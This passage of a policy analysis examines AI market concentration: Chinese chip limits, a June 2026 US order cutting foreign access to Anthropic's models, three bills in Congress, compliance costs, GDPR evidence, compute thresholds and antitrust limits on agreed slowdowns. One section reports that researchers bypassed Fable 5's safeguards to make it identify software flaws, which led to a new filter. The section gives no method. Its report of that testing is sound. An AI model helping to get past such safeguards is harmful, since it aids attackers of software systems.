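China still appears to have several AI developers despite the controls. Investors used to call six leading startups the "Six Tigers", and Parekh still lists them and DeepSeek among the companies that must respond to the November restrictions. Alibaba and Meituan also make large models. However, some of these companies may no longer compete at the frontier, and the tightest restriction is only weeks old.

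A shortage of chips could later reduce the number of Chinese labs. Suppose a lab needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to stay competitive. Chinese companies use the equivalent of a million remotely, enough for ten labs, and all the 910C chips sold by March 2026 would support about seven more. If the November rule ended that remote use, there would be room for about seven labs instead of 17. This estimate leaves out Nvidia chips already in China and Huawei's later production, which would make room for more labs. It also leaves out the need for chips to serve users, which would make room for fewer. Large companies with their own data centres would be the most likely to survive. Huawei would also gain influence over which labs got enough chips, so controls meant to exploit American power over the chip supply could give a Chinese company similar power.

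Nvidia has kept its lead in the world market. If Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much computing power, Nvidia accounts for 96% of the two companies' combined output, and the HHI for those two alone is about 9,260. Nvidia has lost some Chinese orders, but a general shortage of AI chips has probably let it sell the same chips elsewhere. Its position in China is hard to measure because smuggled and rented chips don't count as Chinese sales. The larger risk for Nvidia is that Huawei uses its home market to improve and then exports. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that large-scale exports are unlikely before 2030.

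### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The Next Web reports that export lawyers question whether the department had the power to do this, since foreign customers use the model over the internet and nobody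 ships it abroad.

The government cited national security but did not publish its letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws. These included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so cutting off foreigners could not have kept that ability from China.

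Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its test covered only the reported technique, not everything the model can do. Tech Policy Press notes another possible reason, fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account rests on a single source.

Access returned in stages, with American institutions first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release.

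### How allied governments responded

Several allies had just started to rely on the models. The European Commission gained access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web reports that Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one.

At the G7 summit that week, President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for the French AI industry, Newsday (2026) reports. He also discussed ways to give trusted partners access to the strongest models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

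Some of the funding that looks like a response to the order predates it. Britain already had a £500 million fund for its own AI developers. The European Commission had published a plan for chips, cloud computing and AI on June 3, nine days before the order. The plan projected €422 billion of investment over ten years but didn't settle who would pay. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strictest standard for European control. The order strengthened the case for both programmes.

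### Do such orders spread control or tighten it?

The immediate effect was tighter control by Washington. It showed that it could withdraw a leading model from the whole world within hours, and it then decided which users got access back first. OpenAI limited its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The companies at the frontier now decide less for themselves, but the HHI would not register this because the number of companies did not change.

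Whether control of AI spreads depends on how allies respond over several years. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS, the satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its long alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built or revived their own systems. The threat of losing access therefore led to several more suppliers, all of them states.

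AI is harder to copy than a navigation system in one respect, because a model that matches today's best will be far behind in two years, while a navigation system that works today will still be useful in ten. Europe also needs American chips to train such a model, and with the November rule Washington showed that it is willing to add licence requirements for countries it does not regard as adversaries.

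Chinese open-weight models are the quickest alternative, since they already exist. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about American restrictions may turn to them, and CEPA, another American think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Neither shows how many customers switched because of the order. The large Chinese share of activity on OpenRouter doesn't show this either, because the July 2026 figure covers a single month. China could also restrict its companies' future models, leaving users with the versions they had already downloaded.

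## Would licences and safety rules entrench the leading AI companies?

Safety rules would favour the leading AI companies if every developer had to pay the same amount to comply, because a small company has fewer sales to cover it. The main bills before the US Congress partly avoid this problem, and one puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Some proposals would also slow the leaders down, which could help their rivals catch up. Definitions are a weak point, because the usual test for a frontier model, the computing power used to train it, now misses some of the strongest models.

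### The dispute over regulatory capture

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that commercial incentives could set off "a race to the bottom" and make serious harm from AI more likely. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A lab that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

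Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants the government to write rules that protect its lead. Sacks also thinks the danger is overblown, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying "this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to an approval regime. Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker.

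Liability affects market structure too. A startup with $20 million in assets can't pay more than that, however much harm its model does, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less than it restrains a rich company. But customers may require suppliers to carry insurance, which a startup may not be able to afford.

Other critics share Amodei's worry about the race but distrust him as the one raising it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked in a letter to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

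A leaked draft bill complicates Sacks's accusation. Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop dangerous models than it is now. Anthropic's critics therefore accuse it of seeking both rules that would burden its rivals and rules too light to burden itself. Stigler's theory that industries obtain the regulation that suits them allows for either, but a weak bill would do little to keep newcomers out.

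Support for regulation has also come from companies that are not in the lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown because it has less to lose. The idea of licensing also predates the current ranking. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023.

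### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would regulate frontier AI, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
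| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
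| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rules about size. The version introduced in July sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
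| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

A developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under this version. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. The sponsors presented the size test as a way to spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the July version but has not formally joined the revised one.

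The other two bills could also cover smaller companies. Under the MONITOR Act, a small company with an advanced model would need approval before release unless the bill exempts it. In September, Schiff called for requiring independent monitors "of all companies" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier labs" without giving a size limit, and the sponsors are still asking for advice on the text.

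State laws also affect small companies, because rules that overlap with federal ones add fixed costs. If the federal government and three states each required a separate $2 million audit, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 16% of it on audits, compared with 4% for a single audit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act barred states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But ARI and its allies opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

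### Compliance costs and delays

In the entry model, a higher fixed cost reduces the number of firms the market can support. Suppose that compliance costs $20 million a year. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier spends about $333 million a year on developing AI, so compliance would add 6% to that spending. It would add 0.6% for a company at the bottom of the very large tier. A leading cluster of chips costs $3–5 billion, which is a much higher barrier for anyone trying to reach the frontier.

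Waiting for a licence could cost a newcomer more than the paperwork does. A startup that spends $50 million a month would spend $200 million during a four-month wait, before earning anything from its model. An established lab can keep selling its older models while it waits.

A delay that applies only to the leader has the opposite effect. Amodei's proposed wait would stop a lab from using its new model for research, but the lab could carry on with its old one. Suppose the next model needs nine months of work at the old speed, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the lab finishes in six months. With a three-month wait, it does three months of work at the old speed and the remaining six months' worth in four, so it finishes in seven. In general, if the wait lasts w months and the new model speeds up research by a factor of s, the lab loses

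w × (1 − 1/s)

months. With s = 1.5 the loss is one month, and with s = 3 it is two. The wait therefore costs more as AI does more of the research. A rival six months behind could close the gap within a few generations of models if it faced no wait of its own.

If a rule delays "much stronger" AI models, its effect on competition depends on what officials compare a new model with. If they compare it with the best in the world, only the leaders wait. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, a follower that makes a big jump also has to wait, and the gap hardly changes. Slowing the leader may also slow followers, because they learn from leaders' models. An American law would not bind Chinese labs, which could gain more from it than the leader's American rivals.

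The SAFE AI Act could also entrench the leading companies. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a government testing centre limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what they put into development. Suppose the leader's computing power is 100 and a follower's is 50, and each may expand by at most 50% a year. If both expand at that rate, they have 225 and 112.5 after two years. The follower still has half as much, although without the rule it might have raised enough money to catch up. The same fixed ceiling on every company's computing power would let the follower draw even.

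A common ceiling could also make room for more companies by limiting the research race that Sutton described. If AI companies earned $60 billion a year in total before research costs, and competition forced each to spend $20 billion on research, three could break even. If a limit held each company's research spending to $10 billion, six could. The drawback for buyers would be slower progress, which is also the purpose of the limit.

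### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of the best evidence on how a costly rule affects technology suppliers of different sizes. It took effect in May 2018 and made companies answerable for how they handle personal data, including through their suppliers. Most websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of these suppliers collect data about visitors.

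Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 17%. Most of the rise came from suppliers that use personal data, and from larger relative shares for Google and Facebook.

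By the end of 2018, the overall changes in the number of suppliers and their concentration had faded, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Website owners may have prepared for strict enforcement and then relaxed when little came. If so, the lasting effect of a rule depends on how seriously officials enforce it.

Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold, Michail Batikas and Tobias Kretschmer tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). Websites reduced their connections to outside suppliers, even where the law did not apply to them. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost proportionally less, so its market share in advertising and analytics rose. For example, if Google's use had fallen from 100 to 95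 and its rivals' combined use from 100 to 80, Google's share would have risen from 50% to 54%. The data end in late 2018, so they can't show whether Google's gain lasted.

Evidence on new products is more worrying. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the EU's privacy law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. However, compliance can easily cost a small app more than it earns, while a frontier AI model costs so much to develop that the same expense would hardly matter.

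The GDPR applied to companies of almost every size, whereas the FRONTIER Act would exempt most developers and place the heaviest duties on about five. The Act is therefore less likely to increase concentration as the GDPR did. But the GDPR increased concentration partly through customers' choices, and an exemption doesn't protect small suppliers from those. A hospital or a bank might prefer an AI company that has an independent safety audit, so smaller competitors could end up paying for audits that the law doesn't require of them.

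### Problems with size thresholds

Laws that apply only to the most advanced models need a way to identify them. Computing power is an attractive measure because a company can determine it before training is finished. But on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

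Under the July definition in the FRONTIER Act, those models would not count as frontier models. Anthropic would probably still fall under the act, since "most" suggests that at least one model was above the threshold. But some of the act's duties and powers apply to each model separately, so the company would not have to publish a report on a model below the threshold, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the act's emergency orders to suspend it.

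Better algorithms will make this worse. If they keep improving at their recent pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only a quarter as many in 16 months. The July version lets officials raise the threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it.

A compute threshold can even favour the leader. Suppose the best lab trains its model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a less efficient newcomer needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ for a weaker one. If the threshold lies between these figures, only the newcomer has to file reports on its model. Under the FRONTIER Act the harm would be limited, because the expensive duties depend on revenue and spending. Under a licensing law with the same threshold, only the newcomer would need a licence.

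Tests based on money can also miss wealthy labs. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, criticised an earlier draft for sparing wealthy labs with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the startup of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the FRONTIER Act's spending test with fixing this. But the fix looks incomplete because the July summary requires revenue as well as spending, so a lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

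OpenAI has suggested measuring ability instead, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that companies could easily game it. OpenAI and Kaplan's company both have an interest in which measure the government picks.

Congress could update the rules as the technology changes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that later laws could replace the Act's size limits without breaking the rest of it. The difficulty is timing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and by then a given level of performance might need only about a fifth of the computing power.

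### Antitrust limits on agreed slowdowns

Labs might prefer to agree among themselves rather than wait for Congress. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce.

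A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

Governments have also acted against agreements to hold technology back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and the carmakers settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. In both cases the agreement made the public less safe. AI labs would argue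 that their agreements make the public safer, but a court would still ask why companies, rather than the government, should set the limit.

AI companies can lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and a lab that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with anyone. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence.

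Even with government approval, AI labs that meet regularly to discuss safety limits could learn to restrain competition as well as dangerous research. Irwin's account of the 1986 chip agreement suggests that companies can go on holding back output after officials step back. The risk would be smaller if officials set the limits and the labs kept competing on price. Models held to the same limits would also be more alike, which normally makes price competition fiercer.

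### Overseeing a few powerful companies

Some people who want strict oversight may not mind a concentrated industry. With about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside companies is far more practical with five labs than with fifty. Labs may also feel less pressure to rush if they have fewer competitors.

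A small group of companies can organise politically more easily than a large one. Suppose a weaker rule is worth $1 billion to the industry. With five equal companies, each gains $200 million, so any of them might pay for the lobbying by itself. With fifty, each gains $20 million and has more reason to leave the lobbying to others. Officials also find it harder to punish a company they depend on. Blocking one of three leading suppliers could disrupt a third of the customers, including government agencies. Washington sometimes acts anyway, as it did with its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but it reversed that order in 18 days.

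Concentration among AI developers can also weaken their auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own auditor. If those developers are the main customers, an auditor that offends one could lose a fifth of its market. The Foundation for American Innovation expects many auditors to be engineers who once worked at major AI companies, which would bring expertise but also close ties to the companies under review. To address this, the July version of the act would license auditors and require a yearly report to Congress on their independence.

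Government evaluators would not depend on the labs for fees, but they might hope to work for the labs later, and the government would have to match salaries that few agencies can afford. Outside audits are coming even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.
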